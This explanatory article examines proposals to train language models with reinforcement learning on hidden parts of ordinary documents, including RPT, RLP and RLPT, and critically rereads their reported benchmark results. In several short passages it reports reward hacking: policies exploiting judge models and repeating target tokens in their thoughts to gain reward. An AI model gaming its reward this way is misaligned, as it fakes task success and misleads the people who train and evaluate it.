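# Pretraining text as a source of reinforcement-learning tasks

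## The proposal and the claims it rests on

Reinforcement learning on pretraining text is a proposed way of training large language models. A developer takes an ordinary document, such as an encyclopaedia article or a textbook chapter, hides part of it, asks the model to reason about what is missing, and rewards the model when its answer agrees with the original. Language models already learn from such documents by predicting each next word, but reinforcement learning has worked best on a much smaller stock of problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. If the proposal works, nearly any text could supply such problems.

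### Pretraining

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer gathers a very large body of text, the corpus, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

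Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The term is about −0.7 if that probability was one half and about −6.9 if it was one in a thousand, so tokens given low probability dominate the correction.

Next-token prediction needs no human labels because the text contains the answer at every position, which is why pretraining could grow from billions of tokens to trillions. The model also gets a correction at every token from a single pass over the text. But it must predict each token directly, without first generating any text of its own, even where a human reader would stop to work out the answer.

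### Reinforcement learning on a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pretraining and trains the model on text it produces itself. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a task, writes out its reasoning (the chain of thought) and then gives an answer. One complete attempt is a rollout. A grader gives each rollout a score, called the reward, and training changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely.

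A score means little until there is something to compare it with, since a correct answer to an easy question teaches less than a correct answer to a hard one. A common solution is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times, the grader returns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each rollout receives an advantage:

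$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Suppose two of eight rollouts reach the right answer and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a useful reasoning step gets no more credit than an irrelevant remark. The full training formula also limits how far one update can move the policy and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

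When all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the compute used on the task does not improve the policy. A task is effective when some rollouts succeed and others fail. This depends on the policy as well as the task. A problem that no rollout solves today may become effective after more training, and later become too easy.

### Why mathematics and code came first

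The hard part of building a reinforcement-learning task is the grader. An earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second neural network on people's preferences between pairs of answers and uses its output as the reward. This works for almost any request, but the preference data are expensive, and the policy can learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

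*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining), named the alternative reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It replaces the learned reward model with a function that compares the answer with a known one or tests whether the output satisfies a stated constraint. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. For mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. The policy had to mark off its reasoning from its answer, but the reward did not otherwise depend on how it reasoned.

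*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists formal logic, factual questions and games as further domains with automatic checks. It also notes that an incorrect solution can still pass the check, for instance because the test cases cover too little.

The kind of reward affected how long DeepSeek could train on it. Guo and colleagues trained one model on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. For its successor, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because they had found longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. They say a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and they call scaling pure RL to such tasks an open challenge.

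Mathematics and code therefore had two advantages. Answers could be checked easily and reliably, and many problems already came with answers or tests. Even so, the supply of these problems is small compared with a pretraining corpus. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Golden Goose* that RLVR collections typically leave out proofs and medical diagnostic reasoning, because no simple program can mark a long or open-ended answer. Programming problems without tests drop out too. In one collection they describe, only 380,000 of 1,656,000 synthetic problems obtained test cases. Hand-built generators can produce endless puzzles, but a person must design each generator, and designers have not got far beyond hundreds of distinct kinds. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) calls the shortage a "verification data-wall".

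Developers can also pay for new tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI after interviews with people at laboratories and start-ups, distinguish the task from the environment. A task is a prompt together with a grader. An RL environment is the set of actions open to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, together with the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A software repository with a failing test is a typical case: the environment supplies the files and tools, the task is to repair the fault, and the grader runs the tests. Most mathematics problems need no environment in this sense. (Older usage in RL counts the reward function as part of the environment.)

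Laboratories now buy tasks outside mathematics and code, including office work in simulated spreadsheets and sales software. Several interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task and described quality control as the main obstacle to making more. At those prices, a million tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion. A method that turned existing text into usable tasks for a few cents each would let developers afford far more of them.

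### Hiding part of a document

A reconstruction task consists of a document with a part removed, an instruction to recover that part, and a grader that compares the answer with the removed text. Here is a short paragraph with one sentence hidden:

> Careful bakers weigh their flour. A cup can hold from 120 to 150 grams of flour, depending on how tightly the baker packs it. **[hidden sentence]** The bread then turns out dry on one day and sticky on the next.

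The original sentence is "A recipe that calls for four cups may therefore get 120 grams more flour on one day than on another." A policy could reach it by inferring that the effect described in the paragraph's last sentence needs a cause, that the cause must be a varying quantity of flour, and that the range for one cup gives the range for several. None of this reasoning appears in the paragraph. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) see this as the method's main attraction, because text usually records the results of thinking, and a policy that must reason its way to those results may recover some of the thinking behind them.

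Designs differ in how much text they hide. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into methods that reward predicting one token and methods that reward predicting a sentence or longer span. The policy may see only the text before the gap, or the text on both sides, as in the baking example. The answer may be free text or a choice among the true passage and several plausible false ones.

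### Five premises

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave the idea its first prominent statement in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, where they proposed turning web text into a dataset for "general-purpose RL". Set out as an argument, the proposal has five premises:

1. Hiding part of any document yields a task with a known answer.
2. A program or a judge model (a language model that does the scoring) can measure agreement with the hidden part well enough to train on.
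3. The supply of such tasks that still teach the policy something is far larger than the supply of checked mathematics and code.
4. The skill carries over to work other than reconstruction, including work in fields without checkers.
5. The gain is worth more than the same compute would bring in ordinary pretraining.

The conclusion is that RL can grow with the amount of text, as pretraining did.

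The claim about known answers is nearly true by construction, because the developer always has the sentence that was removed. But other sentences could fit the gap just as well, such as "So the same recipe can give two quite different doughs" in the baking paragraph. In practice, developers also select which text to use. Li and colleagues filter their web text with rules and then with a language model, and they discard very short sentences. Lu and colleagues instruct the model that prepares their tasks to return nothing when a web page has no suitable passage. If suitable passages turned out to exist mainly in textbooks and worked solutions, the method would still produce tasks, but RL would grow with the supply of those sources rather than with the supply of text in general.

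Scoring is a more serious difficulty. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* objects that a text can continue in several valid ways, whereas a mathematical problem has a definite answer. A grader that requires the exact words will mark many good answers wrong. Dong and colleagues accept this strictness because it leaves little room for reward hacking. Li and colleagues instead use a judge model that accepts different wording with the same meaning, but Guo and colleagues found that models in this role can be exploited.

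The premise requires only that the score be good enough, and training does tolerate some error. *DeepSeekMath* notes that even a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps contains about 20% wrong labels. Random errors mostly slow learning, but systematic errors, such as a preference for the most conventional phrasing, train the policy toward unintended behavior, and adding tasks strengthens the effect. If scoring fails this way, a vast supply of documents does not help, and both the strong and the modest versions of the proposal fail.

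The number of sentences in a corpus is also a poor guide to the number of effective tasks. A task gives no training signal if every rollout succeeds, as may happen with a stock phrase, or if every rollout fails, as may happen with the street where a meeting took place. Barber and Denain report that several people who build or use tasks want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and that one suggested dropping a task once the policy succeeds in about 70% of attempts. Reconstruction tasks face the same limits, and the easier ones stop being useful as the policy improves. If the effective tasks run out early, reconstruction would provide only another finite dataset, perhaps a good one, and the comparison with the growth of pretraining would no longer hold.

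Almost nobody needs missing sentences restored, so training a model to restore them is valuable only if the reasoning it rewards is useful for other tasks. The skill might carry over to mathematics and code, where checkers already exist, or to legal advice, medical judgement and good prose, where they mostly do not. But a policy might also improve by learning how documents usually continue, which would help with reconstruction and little else. If nothing carries over, the proposal fails. If the skill carries over only to mathematics and code, reconstruction can still be useful for training in those fields, but it would not extend reinforcement learning beyond them. The same doubt applies to mathematics tasks, which one founder told Barber and Denain carry over poorly to other capabilities.

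Even a real gain from reconstruction has to justify the compute it takes. In ordinary pretraining the model passes over a sentence once and gets a correction at every token, while in reconstruction it generates several long rollouts and gets only one score for each. The fair comparison is therefore with what the same compute would achieve in continued pretraining (further next-token training on an already pretrained model) or in some other low-compute use of the same text. Tang and colleagues dispute that reconstruction does better than these alternatives. If it does worse, the method might work exactly as described and still be a poor use of compute. An exception would arise at the data wall, the point at which the supply of good human-written text limits further pretraining, because a developer with spare compute and no fresh text may accept a smaller gain per unit of compute.

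### The strong and the weak conclusion

The proposal has a strong and a weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that RL no longer needs checkers, because wherever people have written enough, a model can learn to reason well by reconstructing what they wrote. This requires all five premises, including the demanding form of transfer and a supply of effective tasks that grows with the corpus. The weak conclusion is that reconstruction is a useful extra stage, either before RLVR or mixed into it. For this, a few hundred thousand good tasks could be enough, transfer to mathematics and code would suffice, and the gain would only have to be larger than that from other uses of a single stage's budget.

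Papers in this line of work often claim both the strong conclusion and the weak one. Li and colleagues write that their method removes RL's dependence on human annotation, which points towards the strong conclusion, and that it provides a foundation on which RLVR performs better, which is the weak one. Removing annotation is a smaller achievement than removing the checker. A judge model that compares two sentences is itself a checker and makes errors, and the reference sentence it uses was written by a person and serves as the annotation.

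The two conclusions also need different evidence. Suppose a model trained on reconstruction and then RLVR scores higher in mathematics than a model trained on RLVR alone. This result supports the weak conclusion but is almost no evidence for the strong one, because the last part of the training and the test both still relied on a checker. Evidence for the strong conclusion would have to come from fields without checkers, where someone must first find a trustworthy way to grade the results.

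## Rewards for predicting the next token

The smallest reconstruction task is to predict a single hidden token. This is the same task as in pretraining, except that the policy may reason before it answers. A corpus contains nearly as many of these tasks as it has tokens.

### Quiet-STaR

More than a year before the recent proposals, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B to think before each token. The model writes several short thoughts after every token of a web page. It predicts the following tokens with and without each thought, and a small added network sets the weight of each prediction in a mixture. The reward for a thought is the log-probability that the mixture gives to the real continuation, minus the average of this value over all the thoughts at that position. Training makes the above-average thoughts more likely.

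Training on technical web pages raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 5.9% to 10.9%, and its score on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, from 36.3% to 47.2%. The model had not trained on either test. Training on a more general web corpus raised the scores less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Thoughts barely improved the prediction of an average token and helped mainly with hard ones, such as the name of the theorem that a proof needs next. Thoughts help a real model by letting it break a difficult prediction into smaller steps, though Zelikman and colleagues point out that a perfect language model would, in principle, gain nothing from them.

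One of the helpful thoughts that Zelikman and colleagues print is almost the answer itself. The document describes one half of a proof as tending to be the "trickiest for students", and the thought just before those words describes it as "the more difficult". Dong and colleagues report that policies tend to exploit this kind of reward by repeating the target token inside the thought. The policy cannot see the target, so it has to guess. Zelikman and colleagues ignored negative rewards because this made training more stable, but it may also have encouraged guessing, since the policy could earn a reward for a lucky guess without being penalized for unlucky ones.

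Thoughts also slow the finished model, since it generates many extra tokens for each token of output. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes a follow-up method that trains the model in stages until it can again predict tokens without generating thoughts first.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, replaced helpfulness with correctness. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which they published in June 2025, the policy reads a document up to some position, writes a chain of thought and puts its prediction in a box. The reward is

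$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prediction is an exact prefix of the remaining text and ends on a token boundary} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dong and colleagues give the example "Electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance squared", cut off after "charge". If "size" and "and" are each one token, the predictions "size" and "size and" both score 1. The prediction "siz" scores 0 because it stops inside a token, and "magnitude" scores 0 although it means much the same. Adding a second word to a correct prediction can't raise the score, but it can lower it if the word is wrong. Dong and colleagues also tried a reward for the first token alone and two rewards that gave partial credit for wrong answers. All three performed about as well as the exact-match reward.

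Many tokens are too easy to be worth reasoning about. The researchers filtered these out by running a small model over the text and measuring the entropy of its 16 most likely next tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many candidates. They kept only positions where the entropy exceeded a threshold. The policy then made 8 attempts to predict the token at each position, and GRPO turned the scores into updates. The main run had 1,000 steps of 256 positions each, for a total of about 256,000 positions and at least two million rollouts.

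Few of these positions gave a training signal at first, even though the correct answer was known for every one. Before training, the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts on between 8.5% and 19% of the tested positions, depending on which of seven prompts introduced the task. From step 500, training used dynamic sampling, which replaces tasks on which all rollouts get the same score.

They tested the result on 200 held-out samples, sorting positions by entropy. Even the "easy" positions had an entropy above 0.5, so the most predictable tokens do not appear in these accuracy figures:

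| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, plain prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The starting model predicted the next token much less accurately when it reasoned first than when it did not. RPT raised its accuracy with reasoning from 3.31% to 45.11% on easy positions, but most of that rise only made up for this deficit. The gain over prediction without reasoning was between 3.3 and 4.1 percentage points, and it required generating a chain of thought for every token. With RPT, the 14-billion-parameter model matched a related 32-billion-parameter model without RPT.

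Dong and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with training compute $C$, and fitted the curve

$$P(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + P^*$$

where $P$ is next-token accuracy and $A$, $\alpha$ and $P^*$ are constants estimated from the data. The fit was close at each level of difficulty. But each curve had three free constants and only six measurements, taken between step 100 and step 1,200. For a rising curve of this shape, $P^*$ is also a ceiling, so the fit predicts that gains will level off. It shows that accuracy on one kind of text was still improving smoothly over a twelvefold range of compute, which is much less than the evidence behind the scaling laws of pretraining.

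The benchmark gains were modest. With reasoning switched on for both models, RPT raised accuracy from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, and from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic and professional subjects. Within MMLU-Pro, mathematics rose from 86.0% to 91.5%, while economics fell from 81.5% to 78.5%. Dong and colleagues claim leads of 7 and about 22 points over the 32-billion-parameter model on the two tests, but their table shows leads of 1.8 and 14.6 points. The larger figures match the lead over the 14-billion-parameter starting model. Both comparison models answered without reasoning, so these leads combine the effect of RPT with the effect of reasoning.

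### What the RPT experiment tested

Dong and colleagues present RPT as a way to use web text, but they trained on OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems with solutions, which is close to the material that RLVR already uses. The policy, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, itself partly a product of RLVR. The experiment therefore shows that next-token rewards can improve a policy that already reasons, on text full of reasoning. They acknowledge both limits and leave tests on general web text and with an ordinary pretrained model for future work.

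The comparison with continued pretraining is also weaker than it looks. "Reinforcement Pre-Training" tested three models on 200 questions with checkable answers, before and after a short round of RLVR on 256 other questions. The starting model scored 51.2 before RLVR and 52.7 after it, while the RPT model scored 56.3 and 58.3. The third model, which had continued ordinary next-token training on OmniMATH, scored 10.7 and 13.0, far below the starting model.

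The third model had lost four-fifths of its accuracy, so continued pretraining destroyed an ability the model already had, rather than just teaching it less than RPT did. A likely cause is that the finished solutions in OmniMATH differ in style from the model's long chains of thought. Training on those solutions teaches the model to leave out the false starts and checks it relied on, though Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation. An ordinary pretrained model would have been a fairer baseline because it has no such habit to lose.

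The better comparison is with the untouched starting model, which RPT beat by 5.1 points before RLVR and 5.6 after. That is about 10 or 11 of the 200 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. *LoopRPT* (2026), which adapts the idea to models that run the same layers several times before each token, describes a cleaner control. It starts each method from the same checkpoint and uses the same data, number of steps and schedule, so only the training objective differs. However, it also uses OmniMATH as its training text.

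There is also a theoretical objection. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* calls success at predicting the next token a "pseudo-reward", because it only stands in for success at a real task. Without the chain of thought, little would separate the method from pretraining, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out. The remaining difference is in how much each token counts. If the policy answers directly and gives the correct token probability $P$, its expected reward is $P$, and the gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) is

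$$\nabla P = P \, \nabla \log P$$

Pretraining follows $\nabla \log P$, where $P$ is the probability the policy gives the correct token. An all-or-nothing reward has expected value $P$, so its gradient is $P \nabla \log P$. This multiplies each token's influence by the probability the policy already gives it, so a token at 0.5 gets 500 times the weight of a token at 0.001. GRPO's normalisation reduces this imbalance, but it cannot help when no rollout succeeds. Exact matching therefore tends to neglect the tokens from which a model learns most in pretraining.

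### Rewarding a gain in probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid this problem by scoring probabilities instead of guesses. Their method, which comes mainly from the chip company NVIDIA, asks the policy to write a thought $c$ and then measures how much the thought helps to predict the actual next token $x_t$:

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \text{text}, c) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid \text{text})$$

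The policy $p_\theta$ receives the text so far and the thought, while the baseline $\bar{p}_\phi$, an older version of the same network, receives only the text. The reward is positive when the policy gives the real next token a higher probability than the baseline does. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call this an information-gain reward.

For an example, take the end of the baking paragraph, "The bread then turns out dry on one day and sticky on the next", and hide everything from "sticky" onwards. Suppose the baseline gives "sticky" a probability of 0.20 and the policy writes four thoughts. The advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, which is 4/3 for a group of four:

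| Thought | Probability of "sticky" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flour varies, so the fault should reverse | 0.50 | +0.92 | +1.01 |
| Another fault in the bread will follow | 0.30 | +0.41 | +0.33 |
| The passage is about baking | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| The next word will be a weekday | 0.10 | −0.69 | −1.13 |

Training makes the tokens of the first two thoughts more likely and those of the last two less likely. Under RPT, the model would learn nothing from the group if all four attempts ended in a wrong word such as "wet". Under RLP, the first thought is rewarded for coming closer to the correct word, and nearly every position gives some training signal. RLP therefore does not need RPT's entropy filter.

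**The lagged baseline.** After each step, the baseline's parameters move a thousandth of the way towards the policy's:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta$$

Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the baseline should follow the policy slowly because a fixed baseline would soon be too weak for a useful comparison, while one that always matched the policy would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. They add that the policy cannot gain by making the baseline worse, since the policy itself would have to get worse first.

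However, the baseline has no effect on the update in the published algorithm. It is the same for all thoughts in a group, so it shifts all their rewards equally, and subtracting the group's average removes it. If the baseline in the example had given "sticky" a probability of 0.40, every reward would have been 0.69 lower, but the advantages would have been the same. Comparison with the lagged copy can show whether thinking helps, but the policy learns only from how the thoughts in a group compare with one another, much as in Quiet-STaR.

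In one test, Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried four speeds for the baseline and obtained overall scores from 38.82 to 39.54. If their code follows the published algorithm, the speed could not have caused these differences, so the spread of 0.7 points is a rough measure of the noise between runs.

**The link to cross-entropy.** Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log q(x)$ over the tokens that really occur, where $q$ is the model's prediction, and pretraining works by reducing it. Averaged over the possible next tokens, the RLP reward for a given thought equals the baseline's cross-entropy minus the policy's cross-entropy with that thought:

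$$\mathbb{E}[r(c)] = \text{CE}(p^*, \bar{p}_\phi) - \text{CE}(p^*, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c))$$

where $p^*$ is the true distribution of the next token. RLP thus pursues the same goal as pretraining, but does so by improving the thoughts that precede a prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that after RLP the figure fell from 1.77 to 1.50 on Wikitext-103, a set of encyclopaedia articles.

The logarithm also discourages blind guessing. Suppose a thought only names a word, and the named word is the target, "sticky", one time in five. The policy then gives the named word a probability of 0.95, and when that word is wrong, "sticky" keeps a probability of 0.01. The average log-probability of "sticky" is $0.2 \times (-0.05) + 0.8 \times (-4.61) = -3.69$, compared with $-1.61$ for a plain prediction of 0.20. Naming a word improves the average only when the policy has good grounds for its choice.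 This answers part of Dong and colleagues' objection to helpfulness rewards, provided that the policy is also penalized for its failures, as it is in RLP.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the reward as dense and available at every position, but in their experiments they applied it to one randomly chosen token per document. A run of 200 steps, with 512 documents per step, processed about 170 million tokens and scored about 102,000 of them, fewer than were scored in RPT's main run.

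### RLP against RPT

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model without reasoning training, which Dong and colleagues had left untested. After one pass through the same OmniMATH text, the model averaged 41.69 across mathematics and science with RPT and 43.35 with RLP. Before this training, it scored 34 or 35, depending on how one counts the science tests. RPT can therefore improve an ordinary pretrained model, and RLP's lead here was only 1.66 points, though it scored far fewer tokens.

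In a second comparison, described as FLOP-matched, both methods scored the same number of tokens from a mixed collection of reasoning questions. RLP reached 42.86, while RPT reached 35.68 and hardly improved on the starting model. This is consistent with RPT having few effective tasks. A weak policy seldom predicts the exact token, so most positions give RPT no signal, and it needs many more of them to learn. The size of RLP's lead is less certain, because the relative lead is given as 20.12% in the main text and 16.23% in the appendix, while averaging the published mathematics and science scores gives about 19%.

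RLP also worked on more kinds of text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the small model separately on six collections of 170 million tokens each, and its average score rose from 34.19 to between 41.43 and 43.36. Academic papers and mathematics textbooks did about as well as curated reasoning problems. A web collection did too, although it consisted of question–answer pairs drawn from web pages.

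These results favor the proposal, since they suggest that nearly any text will work. But they may also mean that the text matters little and the policy mainly learns to reason at length before it answers. A run on a billion tokens of general pretraining data scored 40.90, below all six of the shorter runs. It used a different mixture, so it isn't a clean test of scale, but it provides no evidence that training on more text improved performance.

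### How much of the gain is new ability

In the main experiment with the small model, Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with continued pretraining on the same billion tokens. Their table of averages mistakenly divides the sum of five mathematics scores by six. With that corrected, the overall average is 31.9 for the starting model, 32.9 after continued pretraining and 38.1 after RLP. This average counts mathematics once and science twice, once for greedy answers (the model always takes its likeliest next token) and once for the average of four sampled answers.

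In mathematics, continued pretraining achieved most of RLP's gain. It raised the average from 29.2 to 36.9, while RLP raised it to 38.1. The larger difference was in science, where continued pretraining did harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it lowered the score from 50.08 to 41.95, and RLP raised it to 56.14. (A separate test at equal compute also favoured RLP, though the result depends on how one counts the cost of rollouts.)

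A model can do badly on such tests because it lacks the knowledge, or because it fails to reason and answer in the expected form. RLP seems to have corrected much of the second kind of failure. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same small model 62.63 on MMLU and 75.44 on GSM8K, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured 50.08 and 54.16 before RLP, and 56.14 and 74.48 after it. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports 78.24 on MMLU and 91.66 on GSM8K for their larger model, which scored 54.12 and 72.31 as the RLP baseline, and 78.76 and 85.98 after RLP. The test conditions differ, so these figures are not exactly comparable, but on these tests RLP brought the models roughly to levels that their developers had already obtained by other means.

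An early checkpoint of the larger model scored 11.59 on MMLU, where random choice among four options would give 25. A score that low must include many answers that the grader could not use. The limit that Hatamizadeh and colleagues set on thought length during training also affected scores. A limit of 512 tokens lowered the small model's average from 34.03 to 24.65, while a limit of 2,048 tokens raised it to 42.17. RLP evidently changes how a model writes out its answers, in addition to any effect it has on reasoning.

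### The lead after post-training

If RLP mainly teaches a model to reason and answer in a usable form, later training should teach the same thing to models that skipped RLP. Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave all their models the same supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on worked answers, followed by RLVR on 7,500 mathematics problems. After this post-training, the small RLP model's lead over the base model shrank from 6.2 points to 3.3, and its lead over the model given continued pretraining shrank from 5.2 to 2.7.

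The larger model is Nemotron Nano 12B v2, with 12 billion parameters. Here the baseline completed its ordinary pretraining on 20 trillion tokens. The RLP version started from a checkpoint at 19.8 trillion and trained on another 250 million:

| Tests | Baseline | RLP | Baseline, then post-training | RLP, then post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.38 | 65.33 | 70.16 | 74.93 |
| Science, greedy answers | 34.51 | 57.26 | 58.91 | 64.52 |
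| Science, sampled answers | 32.54 | 61.37 | 66.86 | 64.83 |
| Overall | 42.81 | 61.32 | 65.31 | 68.09 |

RLP's overall lead over the baseline fell from 18.5 points before post-training to 2.8 afterwards. RLP made 32% fewer errors than the baseline before post-training but only 8% fewer afterwards, so the lead did not shrink just because both models were approaching the maximum score.

On sampled science answers, RLP's lead of 28.8 points turned into a deficit of 2.0. The baseline scored higher on MMLU-Pro, by 73.21 to 66.96, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 52.15 to 49.62, while RLP kept its lead on MMLU. After post-training, RLP leads by 5.2 points when mathematics is averaged with greedy science answers, but by only 1.4 when it is averaged with sampled ones. Much of the lead in mathematics comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems, on which RLP scored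 75.00 and the baseline 62.19.

In *RLP* (ICLR 2026), the RLP models kept improving when they received the same post-training as the baselines, and they stayed ahead overall, but their lead shrank in both models tested. Post-training added 22.5 points to the larger baseline and only 6.8 to its RLP version, as one would expect if the two kinds of training largely teach the same things. The abstract states that with identical post-training "the gains compound", but if they had compounded in the usual sense, the lead would have grown.

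*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study of ordinary pretraining, found a similar overlap. Later RL helped most when pretraining had only partly covered the necessary skills, and added little when it had covered them well.

A lead of about three points after full post-training would still be useful to a developer, and it is the kind of result needed to support the weak conclusion. It is larger than the 0.7-point spread between the baseline-speed runs, although that spread was measured on the small model before post-training and only roughly indicates the noise in the final scores. The large gains before post-training are poor evidence of what RLP adds to a finished model, because supervised fine-tuning and RLVR would produce most of those gains without it.

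## Rewards for restoring hidden passages and answering questions drawn from documents

Under a next-token reward, a model may generate hundreds of tokens of reasoning to predict one word. That word may need no reasoning, or several others may fit equally well. A sentence more often contains a complete step of an argument. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for hiding sentences, since each reward then covers more text and predicting a sentence generally takes more reasoning than predicting a token.

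Longer answers are harder to score. The hidden sentence about flour has 20 words, and a policy that gave each correct word a probability of one half would reproduce it exactly about once in a million attempts. Designers therefore use a judge model to compare meanings, or they restrict the possible answers so that a program can check them.

### Predicting the next sentence

Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, call their method reinforcement learning on pre-training data (RLPT). They released a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version with new experiments at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

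In the preprint, the policy trains on two tasks. In one, it reads a document up to some point and predicts the next sentence. In the other, it fills in a gap after reading the preceding text and the sentence that follows. The revised version keeps only the first task. In both versions, ordinary software divides the text into sentences. Li and colleagues also tried using a language model to divide it into reasoning steps, but saw no clear improvement.

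One example comes from a published solution to a school mathematics problem. Five pupils guess how many legs a hen, six dogs and seven palpigrades (tiny relatives of spiders) have in total. The solution uses $x$ for the number of legs on a palpigrade and writes the total as $2 + 24 + 7x = 7(x + 3) + 5$, so the total must leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The visible text ends there. The policy divided each guess by 7, found that only 82 left a remainder of 5, and predicted that Edith, who had guessed 82, was right. The hidden sentence gives the same conclusion in different words. A policy that only knew how such solutions usually continue could have named Edith only by luck.

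A judge model scores the prediction. If $s_i$ is the hidden sentence and $s_{i+1}, s_{i+2}, \dots$ are the sentences after it, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prediction means the same as the opening part of } s_i, s_{i+1}, s_{i+2}, \dots \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At first, the judge compared the prediction with $s_i$ alone and required the same content. This failed because sentences vary widely in how much they contain. Li and colleagues explain that one sentence may hold a single formula and another the full solution to part of a problem. A policy that correctly predicted the formula and then continued to the solution scored 0 for saying too much. The researchers therefore showed the judge several of the following sentences and told it to accept any prediction that matched their beginning. The policy then earned rewards more often, fewer tasks ended with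 all eight rollouts failing, and benchmark scores rose. Even under this looser rule, the average training reward stayed at about 0.2 or below, so roughly four out of five predictions failed.

As in RPT, adding more to a correct prediction can only lower its score. A policy could also try to pass with a vague prediction. In the revised version, the judge's instructions require a prediction to keep every specific detail, not just simplify or summarize the original. The earlier instructions did not make this requirement explicit.

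### What RLPT added

A pretrained model often can't follow the instructions for these tasks, so Li and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on instruction-following examples. They call this stage the cold start. It is the right baseline for RLPT, because the untouched models did so badly that almost any further training would have helped. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, scored 4.2% on MMLU, far below chance. The preprint reports these changes from the cold start to the end of RLPT:

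| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 34.7 → 36.2 | 16.7 → 28.3 | 30.0 → 33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.7 → 64.8 | 31.3 → 39.4 | 50.6 → 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64.9 → 68.3 | 45.5 → 47.5 | 57.1 → 59.1 |

Llama's 11.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is the largest in the table but the least informative. Before RLPT, the model scored well below the 25% expected from guessing on this four-option test, so part of the gain probably came from answering in a usable form. The Qwen models started from more plausible scores and gained two to four points on average.

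The preprint reports Qwen3-4B's scores on five mathematics tests. RLPT raised the average from 46.0 to 51.8 and the score on AIME24, a 2024 American competition for strong school students, from 20.6 to 27.2. RLVR without RLPT scored slightly higher, with an average of 52.5 and 27.6 on AIME24. A model that received both reached 54.3 and 29.9. RLPT's average lead on the five tests therefore fell from 5.8 points before RLVR to 1.8 points afterwards, much as RLP's lead had shrunk after post-training. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the remaining 2.3-point lead on that test is less than one extra problem solved.

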